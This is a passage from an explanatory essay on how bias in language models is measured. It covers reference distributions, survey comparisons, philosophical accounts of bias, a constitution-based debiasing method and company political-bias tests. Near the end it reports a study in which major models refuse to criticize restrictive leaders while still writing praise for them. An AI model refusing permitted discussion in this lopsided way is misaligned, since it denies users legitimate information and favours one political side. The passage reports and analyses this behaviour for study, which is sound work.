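The threshold also treats common and rare groups differently, because the lift cannot exceed 1/P(b). Suppose men make up half of a model's characters and 90% of its engineers. The lift is 1.8, so the association doesn't qualify. A group that makes up 2% of characters overall and 4% of engineers has a lift of 2 and qualifies if the sample is large enough, although its share is only two percentage points higher among engineers.

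### Locally correct answers

Some factual questions, such as "What is the legal drinking age?", have different correct answers in different countries. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) put 44 such questions to 32 models in 12 languages without naming a country. They had collected the correct answers for 49 language-country combinations, 2,156 answers in all. In choosing this reference, they assume that the language of a question indicates which countries are relevant.

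For languages other than English, they measured bias towards the United States as

US bias = observed share of US answers − expected share of US answers

The observed share is the proportion of questions for which the reply includes the US answer. The expected share is how often that answer is also correct in the countries where people speak the language of the question. Subtracting the expected share from the observed share accounts for answers that are the same in both places. *Location Not Found* gives 21 as the drinking age in both Indonesia and the United States, so a model that answers 21 in Indonesian may be right.

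On average, the US answer appeared in 50% of replies, compared with an expected 26%, which gives a bias of 0.24. Bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

Within each language, Mor-Lan and colleagues used a ratio instead:

regional bias of country c = observed share of c / expected share of c

A country's share is how often the model's answers match that country's answers. The expected share is what a model would produce if it picked one of the language's countries at random for each question and gave that country's answer. A ratio of actual to expected share above 1 means the country is overrepresented. Spain, Mexico and France were above 1, while Honduras, Bolivia and Haiti were below.

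This is an equal-shares reference applied to countries instead of genders. Weighting countries by their number of speakers could reverse the result, because a tenfold increase in a country's population raised its ratio by only 0.19 on average. Suppose two countries share a language, one with 100 million speakers and the other with 10 million, and their answers always differ. If their ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, the model gives the larger country's answer 55% of the time and the smaller country's 45%. But the larger country has 91% of the speakers and the smaller has 9%. If the reference were these shares of speakers, the ratios would be about 0.6 and 5, so the smaller country would be overrepresented.

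Replies that list several answers cause another problem, because the reference assumes that each reply gives only one. Suppose a language is spoken in three countries, two that use 112 as the emergency number and one that uses 911. If each reply gives the number of a country picked at random, the countries' expected shares of matches are 40%, 40% and 20%, because 112 matches two countries at once. A reply that correctly lists both numbers matches each country once, so each gets an observed share of 33%. The ratios of observed to expected share are then 0.83, 0.83 and 1.67, and a complete answer appears biased towards the country that uses 911.

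Lists also affect the measure of US bias. On average, the model added the US answer to the correct local one in 17.5% of replies and replaced the local answer with the US one in 6.5%. The measure counts both as bias, although users still get the correct local answer when the US answer is only added.

Models with instruction training gave more answers per question than the same models without it, and had a higher US bias and generally a lower regional bias. The increase in the number of answers correlated at 0.95 with the increase in US bias, so much of the rise may come from longer lists. Mor-Lan and colleagues reply, in effect, that the longer lists are slanted because the foreign country models add is so often the United States.

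If the prompt names the country, only one answer is correct, so there is no need to weight countries. Mor-Lan and colleagues also tested prompts of this kind. Among models that answered more than 70% of these questions correctly, US answers tended to make up a larger share of the more accurate models' errors. The preference for US answers is therefore not just an effect of ambiguous questions.

### Survey answers

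For questions of opinion, researchers often use survey respondents' answers as the reference. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) established this approach with OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls. The reference for each question is the share of respondents who chose each answer, weighted to correct for groups that the poll over- or undersampled. The paper computes one reference for the US public and one for each of 60 demographic groups.

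"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" uses the Wasserstein distance, as Huang and colleagues did for sentiment, because many survey answers form a scale. It divides the distance by its maximum. If every respondent answers "A great deal" on a four-point scale, the distance is 0.33 for a model that always answers "A fair amount" and 1 for a model that always answers "Not at all".

The nine models tested, all now old, differed from the US public on most topics about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Training on human feedback often made the match worse. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had such training, matched every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, less closely than ada, an early OpenAI model without it. text-davinci-003 also tended to give only a group's dominant view, in one case expressing more than 99% approval of Joe Biden.

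Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA "a probe rather than a benchmark" because an exact match with the US public may not be desirable. No model could match every group anyway, because the groups disagree.

Matching a population is also a different task from answering one person well. Suppose 60% of the public would answer yes to a question and 40% no. A model that answers yes 60% of the time has a distance of zero from the public, but it matches a randomly chosen person's answer only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A model that always answers yes has a distance of 0.40 but matches that person's answer 60% of the time.

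Someone who asks a model for advice usually wants neither. A reply drawn from the public's answers would give that person the opinion of a randomly chosen stranger. The result could be worse on factual questions. If 30% of the public held a false belief, a model that matched the public would state that belief in 30% of its replies to questions about it.

The shape of the reference distribution also affects the score. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) compared three small open models with the World Values Survey on one question, "How important is God in your life?", which respondents answer on a scale from 1 to 10. They described 63 kinds of people by country, sex, age and education, and asked each model to answer 100 times for each description. The scores below are Wasserstein distances divided by nine, the largest possible distance on the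 scale. Slovakia stands in for Poland, which was missing from that round of the survey.

| Respondents | Bielik 11B (Polish) | Gemma 3 12B (American) | Qwen3 4B (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.436 |
| Slovakia | 0.249 | 0.306 | 0.286 |
| United States | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.348 |

No model came closest to the population of its own country, and the Chinese model was furthest from the Chinese respondents. Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute the other two models' low scores on China, which indicate a close match, to the shape of the reference distribution. Just over half of Chinese respondents chose 1, and a model that nearly always gives the same answer can come close to such a concentrated distribution. The American answers were spread over the whole scale, with peaks at both ends. In the extreme case, where half a population answers 1 and half answers 10, any constant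 answer scores 0.50. The scores for different countries are therefore not directly comparable.

This explanation doesn't fit everything they report. They describe Gemma as answering 7 for nearly every person, including Chinese people. The Chinese average was 2.8. The Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the difference between the two averages, so answering 7 every time would give a score of at least 4.2/9, or 0.47. A score of 0.199 is possible only if Gemma gave much lower answers for Chinese people.

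The reference is also an estimate with its own random error. Some of the 63 descriptions matched only about ten survey respondents, and for those the 95% confidence interval of the score was about 0.30 wide. That width is larger than most differences in the table, although the averages for whole countries are more reliable.

Moving a model towards one reference can move it away from another. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained Bielik on how the five groups it had matched worst, all American, answered other survey questions. Its average distance from those groups fell by 16.8%, but the groups it then matched worst were made up of elderly Chinese people.

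### Ways of eliciting a distribution

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) kept the reference distribution fixed and varied how they obtained the model's distribution. They asked models to answer as a certain group would, such as Democrats or women, and compared the results with that group's real answers. The questions came from OpinionQA, international surveys and a new survey about which books people would like to read.

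They used three methods:

1. Read the probabilities that the model gives to the answer letters as its next token.
2. Ask the model to write a sequence of 30 answers, and count each letter.
3. Ask the model to state the percentage of the group that would choose each answer.

The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers.

| Model | Next-token probabilities | Sequence of 30 | Stated percentages |
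|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |

Giving every option the same probability would score 0.363. GPT-4 does much worse than this by one method and much better by another. It is also further from the human answers than GPT-3.5 Turbo when measured by next-token probabilities, but closer by the other two methods.

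Much of GPT-4's deviation in the first column comes from overconfidence. When Meister and colleagues adjusted the temperature of its next-token probabilities, the distance fell to 0.273. In the sequence method, 30 answers are too few to represent a distribution exactly, so even draws from the true human distribution would score 0.115 on average.

The relevant figure depends on the use. When the reply is a single letter, the next-token probabilities correspond to p(y|x) at a temperature of 1. Stated percentages are better for forecasting a survey.

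Sampling settings similarly affect the results. Czolgowski and Iyasele collected separate answers at a temperature of 0.7, which concentrates a model's output on its most likely answers. A temperature of 1 would probably have brought the models' answers closer to those of populations with widely spread opinions.

### Training and observed human behaviour

After learning from a large body of text, most models are trained further to follow instructions and give replies people approve of. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested whether this further training makes models worse at predicting what people do. They compared 120 pairs of open models, each made up of a base model and an "aligned" model, their term for the version with the further training.

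The models predicted 10,050 decisions people made in games lasting several rounds, such as bargaining over money or deciding whether to trust a seller. For each decision, Shapira and colleagues read the probabilities the models gave to words such as "accept" and "reject", and calculated how well these correlated with what people chose. The base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons. When both models received the same prompt format, the base model still did better about five times as often as the other model.

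The result reversed for simpler decisions. Aligned models won 57 of 71 comparisons on games with a single round and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the bargaining games, by 61 to 32, but base models won by 82 to 4 from the second round on.

Shapira and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing how people should act from how they do act. In single-round games, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a standard game theory solution in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The aligned models' predictions were also closer to this equilibrium than the base models' were. Over several rounds, people retaliate, bluff and respond to what happened earlier, which human raters may not approve of in a model's replies.

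The mathematics of the training makes this plausible. A common method rewards approved replies but penalizes the model for moving too far from the base model. Its ideal result is

p_aligned(y|x) ∝ p_base(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

where r is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and ∝ means that one rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose people retaliate in 40% of cases and cooperate in 60%, and the base model matches them exactly. If cooperation earns 1 more point of reward and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of cooperation by e², or about 7.4. The aligned model then cooperates 92% of the time, a distance of 0.32 from human behaviour. Relative to an empirical reference, the training has created a bias. Relative to an ideal reference that always favours cooperation, it has reduced the distance from 0.40 to 0.08.

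The experiments are weaker evidence about such distances than about predictions, because correlation doesn't measure differences in overall level. If people accept three offers 50%, 60% and 70% of the time and a model predicts 10%, 20% and 30%, the correlation is perfect, but each prediction is 40 percentage points too low. More than half of the possible comparisons were also excluded, because neither model predicted well or because a model gave too little probability to the permitted answers.

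The elicitation method could also have favoured the base models. Shapira and colleagues used next-token probabilities, the method under which GPT-4 did worst in Meister and colleagues' tests. Aligned models might have predicted better if asked to state percentages. But they beat the base models in single-round games and lotteries under the same method, so the method can't be the whole explanation.

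## Whether a reference distribution can be justified as fair

Measurements can show how far a model is from equal shares, a census or a survey, but not which of them it ought to match. In the invented engineer example, the model is 0.40 from equal shares of women and men but only 0.05 from their shares of the workforce. Anyone who calls the model unfair needs an argument for preferring one reference to the other. Philosophers disagree about whether the word "bias" already implies such an argument, and some researchers doubt that anyone could give one for open-ended text.

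### Departure from a genuine norm

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study*, Thomas Kelly (2022) describes bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. The norm may be moral, such as treating people with respect, or it may govern belief, such as following the evidence. Kelly contrasts genuine norms with merely conventional or statistical ones.

An empirical reference becomes a standard only when some norm requires people to match it. A labour survey may report that women hold 15% of engineering jobs, but that figure alone gives a writer no reason to make 15% of fictional engineers women. Forecasters have such a norm, since forecasts ought to be accurate, but it is hard to say which norm a story would break by departing from the survey.

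In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson (2024) compares Kelly's theory with a rival that Johnson helped develop. One strength of Kelly's theory is that it explains why opponents so often accuse each other of bias. People judge others by the norms they themselves accept, so they tend to find departures from those norms in their opponents' thinking but not in their own. If a developer raised the share of women in the engineer stories from 15% to 50%, supporters of equal shares would say the change removed a bias, while supporters of the workforce figure would say it added one.

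There are also apparent counterexamples. A person who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle" departs systematically from a standard, but few people would call this a bias. Conversely, vision scientists call the visual system's assumption that light comes from above a bias, although it usually helps people see correctly. Kelly replies partly by offering an explication, a tidied-up concept for use in theory that need not fit every ordinary use of a word. He also distinguishes a pejorative sense of "bias" from a non-pejorative one, which covers things like bent coins.

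According to Kelly, good and bad biases both violate a presumed norm of symmetry, that one should treat like cases alike. He does not think people should always follow this norm, since a hungry donkey standing exactly between two identical bales of hay has to treat one of them differently or starve.

Symmetry, the norm of treating like cases alike, doesn't determine which reference distribution is fair for the engineer stories, because the result depends on which cases count as alike. If women and men are the like cases, each gender should get half the stories, since the prompt gives no reason to favour either. If individual engineers are the like cases, each real engineer should have the same chance of resembling the character, so women should get 15% of the stories.

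Kelly relies on the non-pejorative sense of "bias" to answer both the counterexamples and sceptics about the external world, granting the sceptics that people are biased against hypotheses such as that life is a dream. Berker argues in *Comments on Kelly* (2025) that the distinction between pejorative and non-pejorative bias fails in both cases, and that we should doubt whether "bias" has a non-pejorative sense at all. Kelly replied in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that some non-evaluative uses of the word are legitimate, and offered a view of what non-pejorative biases are.

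The phrase "biased coin" seems to favour Kelly, because people who use it are not criticizing the coin. Whether Kelly or Berker is right would not change any measurement, since a total variation distance is the same whatever we call it. But if Berker is right, a paper that reports "bias" relative to a census is making a criticism that the census alone can't support.

### What settles an open question

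Johnson and the philosopher Louise Antony share the rival theory that bias is whatever settles a conclusion that the evidence leaves open. In *The Importance of Being Partial*, Antony (2022) starts from the fact that any finite body of evidence is consistent with many hypotheses. People still learn, so something other than evidence, such as a preference for simple explanations, must narrow the choice.

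Johnson illustrates the idea with vision. Suppose a page shows a circle that is light at the top and dark at the bottom. A flat drawing, a bump lit from above and a dent lit from below could all produce the same image on the retina. People see a bump because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. A deep-sea creature whose light usually came from below would do better to assume the opposite, and would then see a dent.

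Social bias works in a similar way. In Johnson's main example, three evaluators reject Mary's application to study mathematics. One has written books arguing that women are worse at abstract thought. Another sincerely believes in equality but finds Mary unsuitable for reasons that would prove unsound if questioned. The third is a program that compares applicants with successful past students, most of whom were men. All three infer that Mary is unsuited to mathematics from the information that she is a woman, so Johnson says they have the same bias in different forms.

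This suits language models, because an evaluator can look for the pattern in p(y|x) without having to find anything like a belief inside the model. Suppose a request for a story about an engineer doesn't specify gender, and a hypothetical model makes the engineer a man 90% of the time. Whatever causes that pattern is a bias in this neutral sense. A model that chose evenly at random would not have this bias, but someone who thinks fiction should resemble the workforce could still object to its choices.

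Antony argues that harmful biases do harm because they operate in the wrong setting. A magician may use a bent coin to entertain, but someone who bets with it against players who assume it is fair is cheating them. Similarly, the engineer model's leaning might do little damage to a novelist who knows about it, but much more in stories that introduce schoolchildren to careers.

Holroyd (2014) objects that such a broad definition counts some biases as helpful, when the aim should be to pick out the problematic ones. She would reserve the term for associations that distort a judgement away from the norms of rationality. Johnson accepts that a neutral account needs a further theory to separate good biases from bad ones.

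Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* makes a different objection, that many typical cases of bias are not best understood as filling a gap in the evidence. One example might be a referee who clearly sees a foul and ignores it to help the home team, since the decision is biased even though the evidence leaves no gap to fill.

Kelly needs a genuine norm before he can call a model biased in the pejorative sense. Johnson and Antony can call it biased without one, but they need a norm to say that the bias is bad. Neither theory supplies the norm needed to justify a reference distribution for a story about an engineer.

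### The sceptical argument

Murray-Rust and colleagues think that "bias" is the wrong word for most of what language models write. Their argument can be set out in three steps:

1. To call something biased is to say that it deviates from a standard.
2. Open-ended text has no agreed standard.
3. Calling open-ended text biased is therefore either empty or a way of taking a position without stating it.

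Murray-Rust and colleagues would rather ask about a model's "positionality", the standpoint its outputs reflect. The term comes from feminist theories of knowledge, and social scientists use it to describe how their own background relates to the people they study. The training text, the judgements of human raters, the developer's specification, the hidden instructions and the conversation each add a layer to a model's position. They reject the idea that a model trained on most of human culture reflects every standpoint, because somebody selected and filtered the text.

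Bias requires a standard only if "standard" can mean any point of comparison, rather than a norm. Calling a coin biased compares it with an even split, but a coin can be biased even if nobody thinks that coins ought to be fair. Johnson and Antony use "bias" in this neutral sense.

Murray-Rust and colleagues claim, less convincingly, that open-ended text offers no decision to audit, no counterfactual output and no protected attribute to test. But they grant that researchers can measure bias in limited situations, such as the choice of pronouns in template documents or of gender in generated images. An evaluator can also often create the missing comparisons by running a prompt many times or changing one detail in it.

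The remaining problem is that people disagree about which reference distribution is fair, but this doesn't mean that every candidate is equally bad. In *Bias Defended*, Kelly argues that an unbiased believer is generally in a stronger position than a biased one to resist the doubts that disagreement raises. His argument is of limited help in justifying a reference distribution, because people also disagree about who is unbiased.

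Even if there is no agreed standard, a claim of bias can be meaningful when it states its reference distribution. "The model is biased" may well be empty or evasive, but "the model is more than 0.10 from equal shares of women and men, averaged over these prompts" is neither. Other researchers can repeat the test and might find the claim false, and anyone who rejects equal shares can see exactly what to dispute. Stating the reference also answers at least part of a question that Murray-Rust and colleagues repeat from earlier research, "'debiased' according to whom and for whom?"

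The argument does succeed against the many papers that use the word without defining it. It also identifies a problem that declaring q(y|x) does not solve by itself. Murray-Rust and colleagues discuss policies that require people to use their real names. An evaluator could test whether such a policy rejects one group's names more often than another's, but would be assuming that somebody has the right to decide what a real name is and that the policy should exist.

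The engineer test likewise relies on a list of genders and on the assumption that a character's gender matters more than, say, accent or age. A complete declaration therefore has to include the answer categories and conditions as well as the reference and tolerance. Even then, it won't cover questions the evaluator didn't think of.

Declaring a reference doesn't justify it, either. A developer could declare that every fictional engineer should be a man, and a model that wrote only male engineers would then have a distance of zero from that reference. The model could accurately be called "unbiased relative to this reference", but that wouldn't show that it was fair. Readers who saw only the word "unbiased" might assume that it was.

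Positionality has a similar difficulty, which Antony calls the Bias Paradox. Feminist critics of objectivity, including Sandra Harding, whose work Murray-Rust and colleagues use, argued that nobody can achieve a neutral standpoint. Antony asks what is wrong with male partiality if all knowledge is partial. A model that portrays every engineer as a man reflects a particular standpoint, but so does a model that portrays half of them as women, so partiality alone can't show that the first is less fair.

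Murray-Rust and colleagues could answer that the fault lies in presenting a position as neutral, which gives a model more credibility than it deserves. They want developers to state positions openly so that others can challenge them. But a company that openly declared a preference for male engineers would not have that fault, and most people would still object. To explain why, they would have to appeal to a norm such as equal treatment. Murray-Rust and colleagues correctly note that even "no one should be discriminated against" is a particular position that people have not always held, but that doesn't make it wrong.

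Murray-Rust and colleagues' own framework also contains a standard, because it distinguishes the position a developer intends a system to have from the position it has in practice. For example, the filters for C4, a large collection of training text, were meant to exclude harmful material but also removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ people. This systematic deviation is a bias relative to what the developers intended. The two approaches are therefore easier to combine than Murray-Rust and colleagues suggest, since a declared reference makes it possible to measure the leanings whose origins positionality helps explain, including who chose them.

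### What accurate statistics leave open

It is difficult to avoid arguments about norms by requiring a model's probabilities to match the world. Resnik illustrates the difficulty with three true statements about nurses in the United States.

| Statement | What makes it true | May one rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses work in healthcare | The meaning of "nurse" | Yes |
| A nurse at work probably wears blue | Current custom | Yes |
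| A nurse at a formal event probably wears a dress | Most nurses are women | Often not |

Resnik says it would be inappropriate to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit, even if the statistics supported it. Suppose that 4% of the women at the party and 0.5% of the men are nurses. His objection applies even to someone who correctly thinks that a given woman is eight times as likely as a given man to be a nurse, not just to someone who assumes every woman is a nurse and is wrong about 96% of them.

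A language model learns from how often words occur together. "Nurse" appears near "hospital" more often than near "theatre" because of what it means, and near "she" more often than near "he" because of how society is organized. Resnik argues that training on text gives a model no basis for telling these cases apart. He accepts that a model can describe the difference, or give less biased answers when asked directly, but he does not accept that this removes the underlying association. Even if he is wrong about models, a reference distribution taken from the training text has the same limitation, because it contains the frequencies but does not record which of them are acceptable to use.

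Some bad inferences from true statistics are errors in reasoning. Suppose a mathematics programme once admitted 90 men and 10 women, and half of each group went on to successful careers. The successful graduates are then 45 men and 5 women, so 90% of them are men, but men and women succeeded at the same rate. A program like the one that rejected Mary, which looks for applicants who resemble successful graduates, could favour men even though gender did not predict success. Requiring valid inferences as well as accurate figures would rule this out.

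Cases are harder when the inference is valid. One side holds that people should then accept it. Believing what the evidence supports is a plausible norm, so someone who systematically ignored known differences between groups would be biased on Kelly's account. Ignoring differences can also do harm, as when a model gives men and women the same advice about prostate screening. Antony adds that people could not learn from experience without sorting things into groups and generalizing about them. She thinks there is nothing wrong with this tendency in itself and that it leads to prejudice only in bad circumstances.

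The other side points to where the differences come from. Johnson imagines a fourth evaluator, Dr. R, who never sees an applicant's gender and looks only at standardized test scores. Dr. R rejects Mary because her scores are low, and changing the gender on her application would not change the decision. But if women score lower because they have less access to test preparation, Dr. R's method excludes women because of that inequality. Johnson suggests that this could make the method a form of gender bias, even though Dr. R has good intentions and accurate information.

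People may also read too much into a true generalization. Antony cites research by the psychologist Susan Gelman and others suggesting that people unconsciously assume that the members of a group share a hidden nature. Someone who learns that women have lower scores on a test can then come to believe that women are naturally worse at mathematics, which the scores do not support.

Defenders of accurate generalizations can reply that Dr. R has made no mistake about Mary's scores. If something is wrong, it is the unequal access to preparation, or a rule that admits people on scores alone. A college could accept the forecast and still adopt a different rule, such as one that gives extra weight to applicants who had no access to coaching. On this view, people should judge a forecast by its accuracy and apply standards of fairness to the decisions based on it.

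Under this distinction, the reference for a language model's output would depend on the prompt. For "What share of nurses are women?", the reference should be the true figure. For "Write a story about a nurse", the true figure is one consideration among several, because the user isn't asking for a forecast. This seems better than using either the true figure or equal shares for every prompt. It works less well for advice. If a college asks a model which applicants are likely to succeed, the answer is a forecast, but it is also part of a decision about who gets in.

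### Who may set the reference

When accuracy isn't enough to settle the reference distribution, somebody has to choose it. At present, this is often the developer, who writes the model's specification and can train the model to follow it. Murray-Rust and colleagues give the example of the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. They report that models commonly fail to follow their specifications, which outsiders can check when the specification is published. But being able to set a reference doesn't give a developer the right to do so. Murray-Rust and colleagues also observe that people with less power, such as data annotators and users, tend to be the ones who disclose their own positions, while vendors make general claims about their values.

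Another possibility is to give authority to the people a model affects. Te Hiku Media builds Māori language models under a licence that treats the training text as a treasure in the care of the Māori community. This works best when one community has a clear claim to the material. Stories about engineers affect women, men, engineers and children choosing a career, and no organization represents all of them. Even members of one group may disagree about how a model should portray them.

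Public deliberation could include more people, and OpenAI has consulted the public about how its models should behave, but the answers can be hard to combine. Suppose half of a panel thinks that women should make up 50% of fictional engineers and the other half prefers the workforce figure of 15%. The average is 32.5%, which is a distance of 0.175 from each proposal. With a tolerance of 0.10, a model that matched the average exactly would count as biased under both proposals. Murray-Rust and colleagues warn against averaging positions in this way and prefer methods that preserve disagreement. Researchers measuring bias could do this by reporting the model's distance from each reference that has substantial support.

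*Public justification and normatively meaningful bias (2025)* sets a stricter condition. It argues that calling an algorithm biased in policy and advocacy often amounts to a moral demand that others correct it, compensate its victims or restrict its use, and that people who make such demands owe the public a justification. Yet the main accounts of bias assume some form of egalitarianism, and also that any action which helps cause an unjust situation is wrong. Reasonable people reject both assumptions, so the article concludes that these accusations are wrongful and proposes a conception of bias that its authors think the public could accept.

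Dr. R is a good test of this argument. Those who call the method biased because it passes on an existing injustice are relying on one of the disputed assumptions. The argument has less force against a bare measurement, such as "the model is 0.40 from equal shares", because a measurement does not require anyone to act, as "the model is unfair and the company must change it" does. The requirement can also work against developers, since a company that calls its model unbiased may be asking the public to accept a contested standard too. If one reasonable objection is enough to rule out a standard, it is unclear whether any standard would be acceptable.

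### Articles 14 to 17 of the Indian Constitution

Law might seem to avoid these problems, because a legislature or constitutional assembly has already made the choice. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues take this approach with AMBEDKAR, a method named after B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit reformer and principal architect of the Indian Constitution. They argue that a constitution is a better basis than rules of thumb such as balancing a dataset, because it already has legal force and others can check a model's decisions against the constitution's principles.

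They rely on Articles 14 to 17 of the Indian constitution. Article 14 guarantees equality before the law. Article 15 forbids the state to discriminate "on grounds only of religion, race, caste, sex, place of birth", but it permits special provisions for women, children and disadvantaged classes. Article 16 guarantees equal opportunity in public employment, but it lets the state reserve posts for disadvantaged classes that are not adequately represented. Article 17 abolishes untouchability, the practice of excluding the lowest castes.

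The same text therefore supports two references. Suppose a caste group makes up 20% of the population but only 10% of the applicants for some public posts, and all the applicants are equally qualified. If each applicant should have the same chance, the group's expected share of the posts is 10%. If the state reserves posts in proportion to population, the share is 20%. A model that recommends applicants from the group for 10% of the posts matches the first reference and is 0.10 away from the second. A model that recommends them for 20% matches the second and is 0.10 away from the first. With a tolerance of 0.05, each model is biased under one reading of the Constitution and unbiased under the other.

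Reserved posts could be described as an exception to equality or as a way of achieving it. Ambedkar's view favours the second description. According to Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, he thought legal equality insufficient without measures to give disadvantaged groups social and economic power. But this view does not determine a number. Articles 15 and 16 permit the state to make special provision but do not require it, so they allow both references and leave the choice to later decisions. An evaluator could resolve some cases by stating in the prompt whether a post is reserved, since the right answer differs for reserved and open posts.

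Articles 14 to 16 do not settle every case. They concern what the state does, so they do not directly cover news summaries or fiction written by a private company's model. Extending them to such text may be reasonable, but that is the developers' decision.

In practice, AMBEDKAR follows the reading that identity should make no difference, since its metric penalizes a model for restoring a masked group's name. In one example, a community in Uttar Pradesh protested when the government cut back job quotas, and a model that filled in the masked name with "Dalit" received a bias score of 100%. But reserved posts exist for particular groups, so under a reference based on special provision, the text should name the group.

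In another example, an election candidate feels discriminated against. AMBEDKAR's "fair" version makes the speaker a teacher and leaves out the complaint. Someone who reads the Constitution mainly as a remedy for caste discrimination is unlikely to call this an improvement.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues warn of a related danger they call "bias laundering". In their method, a second model, the verifier, chooses among the words the first model proposes. They trained the verifier on about 10,000 questions and answers derived from the four articles. If these questions and answers favour some interpretations of the Constitution over others, or if the verifier retains biases from its earlier training, its choices will be biased but will appear to have constitutional authority. They describe this as perhaps the method's most critical limitation.

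Their own results show this risk. Before the constitutional training, the verifier tended to rank upper castes higher as completions of "[MASK] are good" and lower castes higher as completions of "[MASK] are criminals". The training improved the rankings of lower castes in the positive sentences but only partly corrected their rankings in the negative ones.

They compare the verifier to a constitutional tribunal, but a tribunal hears arguments, gives reasons and can usually have its decisions overturned, while the verifier only ranks words. They also suggest adapting the method to other countries, and propose a collection of constitutional texts that would include those of authoritarian regimes. Including them could be useful for comparison, but it also means that a model could match a constitution perfectly and still be unjust, if the constitution assigned some groups a lower status.

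Mukhopadhyay and colleagues propose using several verifiers to remedy bias laundering. That would help if the verifiers had different faults, but verifiers trained on the same questions would share any interpretation of the articles that those questions contain. It would be more useful to publish the interpretation, including the reference distribution it gives for a prompt about reserved posts, so that Indian lawyers and members of the castes concerned could dispute it.

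## Political questions, where no reference distribution is agreed

The Indian Constitution narrows the choice of reference for questions about caste, though its articles support more than one. No comparable text exists for most political questions, and people who disagree about the answer often also disagree about what a fair reply would be. Some want a model to treat opposing requests equally, while others want its replies to reflect public opinion, follow the evidence or take no side.

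### Rent control under four references

In a hypothetical example, a city is debating rent control, a legal limit on rents. A poll finds 70% of residents in favour and 30% against. A careful review of the research puts 20% of the weight of evidence for the policy and 80% against it. Supporters and opponents ask a model, in their own words, whether the city should adopt the policy, and the model gives everyone the same reply.

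Let y record which side each argument in the reply supports. A reply with three arguments on each side gives p = (0.50, 0.50), which is 0.20 from the poll and 0.30 from the evidence. An evaluator can check for equal treatment by comparing the share of the reply that supports the asker's own view across the two groups of askers. Here that share is half for both groups, so the distance between them is zero.

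The table adds replies that follow the poll or the evidence, and a refusal to discuss the subject, which counts as a separate answer.

| Reply | Equal treatment | Public opinion | Evidence | Takes no side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half for, half against, no verdict | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 70% for, verdict in favour | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | No |
| 20% for, verdict against | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | No |
| Declines to discuss it | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

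With a tolerance of 0.10, no reply passes more than two of the four tests. The balanced reply and the refusal pass the same two, although only the balanced reply contains any information about rent control.

A public-opinion reference, which researchers usually take from surveys, depends on whose opinion counts. Renters, landlords and people hoping to move to the city might all answer the same poll differently. In a variant of this approach, researchers ask users how slanted the replies seem. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. They also found that a small change to the prompt made many models take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. Trust matters to a company that wants customers from all parties, but a model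 could also gain trust by playing down a well-supported finding that many users dislike.

Research may show how rent control affects rents and construction, but it can't settle whether current tenants matter more than people still looking for a home. An evaluator could use the evidence as the reference for "Does rent control reduce construction?" and a different reference for "Should the city adopt rent control?" Separating the factual and value questions seems the best approach to most political questions, though people also disagree about which parts are factual.

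Refusing to take sides can have political effects too. *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (WGAU, 2026) reports a study which found that major models are likely to refuse to criticize restrictive leaders. If a model refuses to criticize a leader but writes praise when asked, it helps the leader's supporters more than the leader's critics.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests

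*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) defines an unbiased reply as one that meets the objectivity standards in the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic, from charged liberal to charged conservative. On the US border with Mexico, for example, the charged liberal version mentions "racist border militarization", while the charged conservative one describes an invasion. The model may match the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should stay neutral.

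The model GPT-5 thinking then scored each reply from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

1. dismissing the user's viewpoint
2. amplifying the user's political language
3. presenting political opinions as the model's own
4. covering one side more than another when the user hasn't asked for one side
5. declining to discuss politics without a good reason

OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says that the GPT-5 models are about 30% less biased than earlier ones. Neutral and mildly slanted prompts produced little or no bias. Replies to strongly charged liberal prompts were less objective than replies to strongly charged conservative ones. The liberal and conservative versions are not counterfactual pairs, so the models may amplify liberal language more readily, or the liberal prompts may have been more provocative.

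Even OpenAI's own reference replies score above zero, so these scores are not divergences, which would be zero for the reference. They are more useful for comparing models than for measuring how far any model is from the ideal. GPT-5 thinking graded its own replies, although OpenAI used the reference replies to check the grader.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. That figure depends heavily on how often people discuss politics. If 1% of replies were political, up to 1% of those could show signs of bias.

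Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) treats a model as unbiased if it helps people with opposing views equally well. The test contains 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, such as persuasive essays, stories and jokes. One prompt in a pair might ask about Democratic healthcare policy and the other about Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of replies for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded whether replies acknowledged opposing perspectives and whether the tested model refused.

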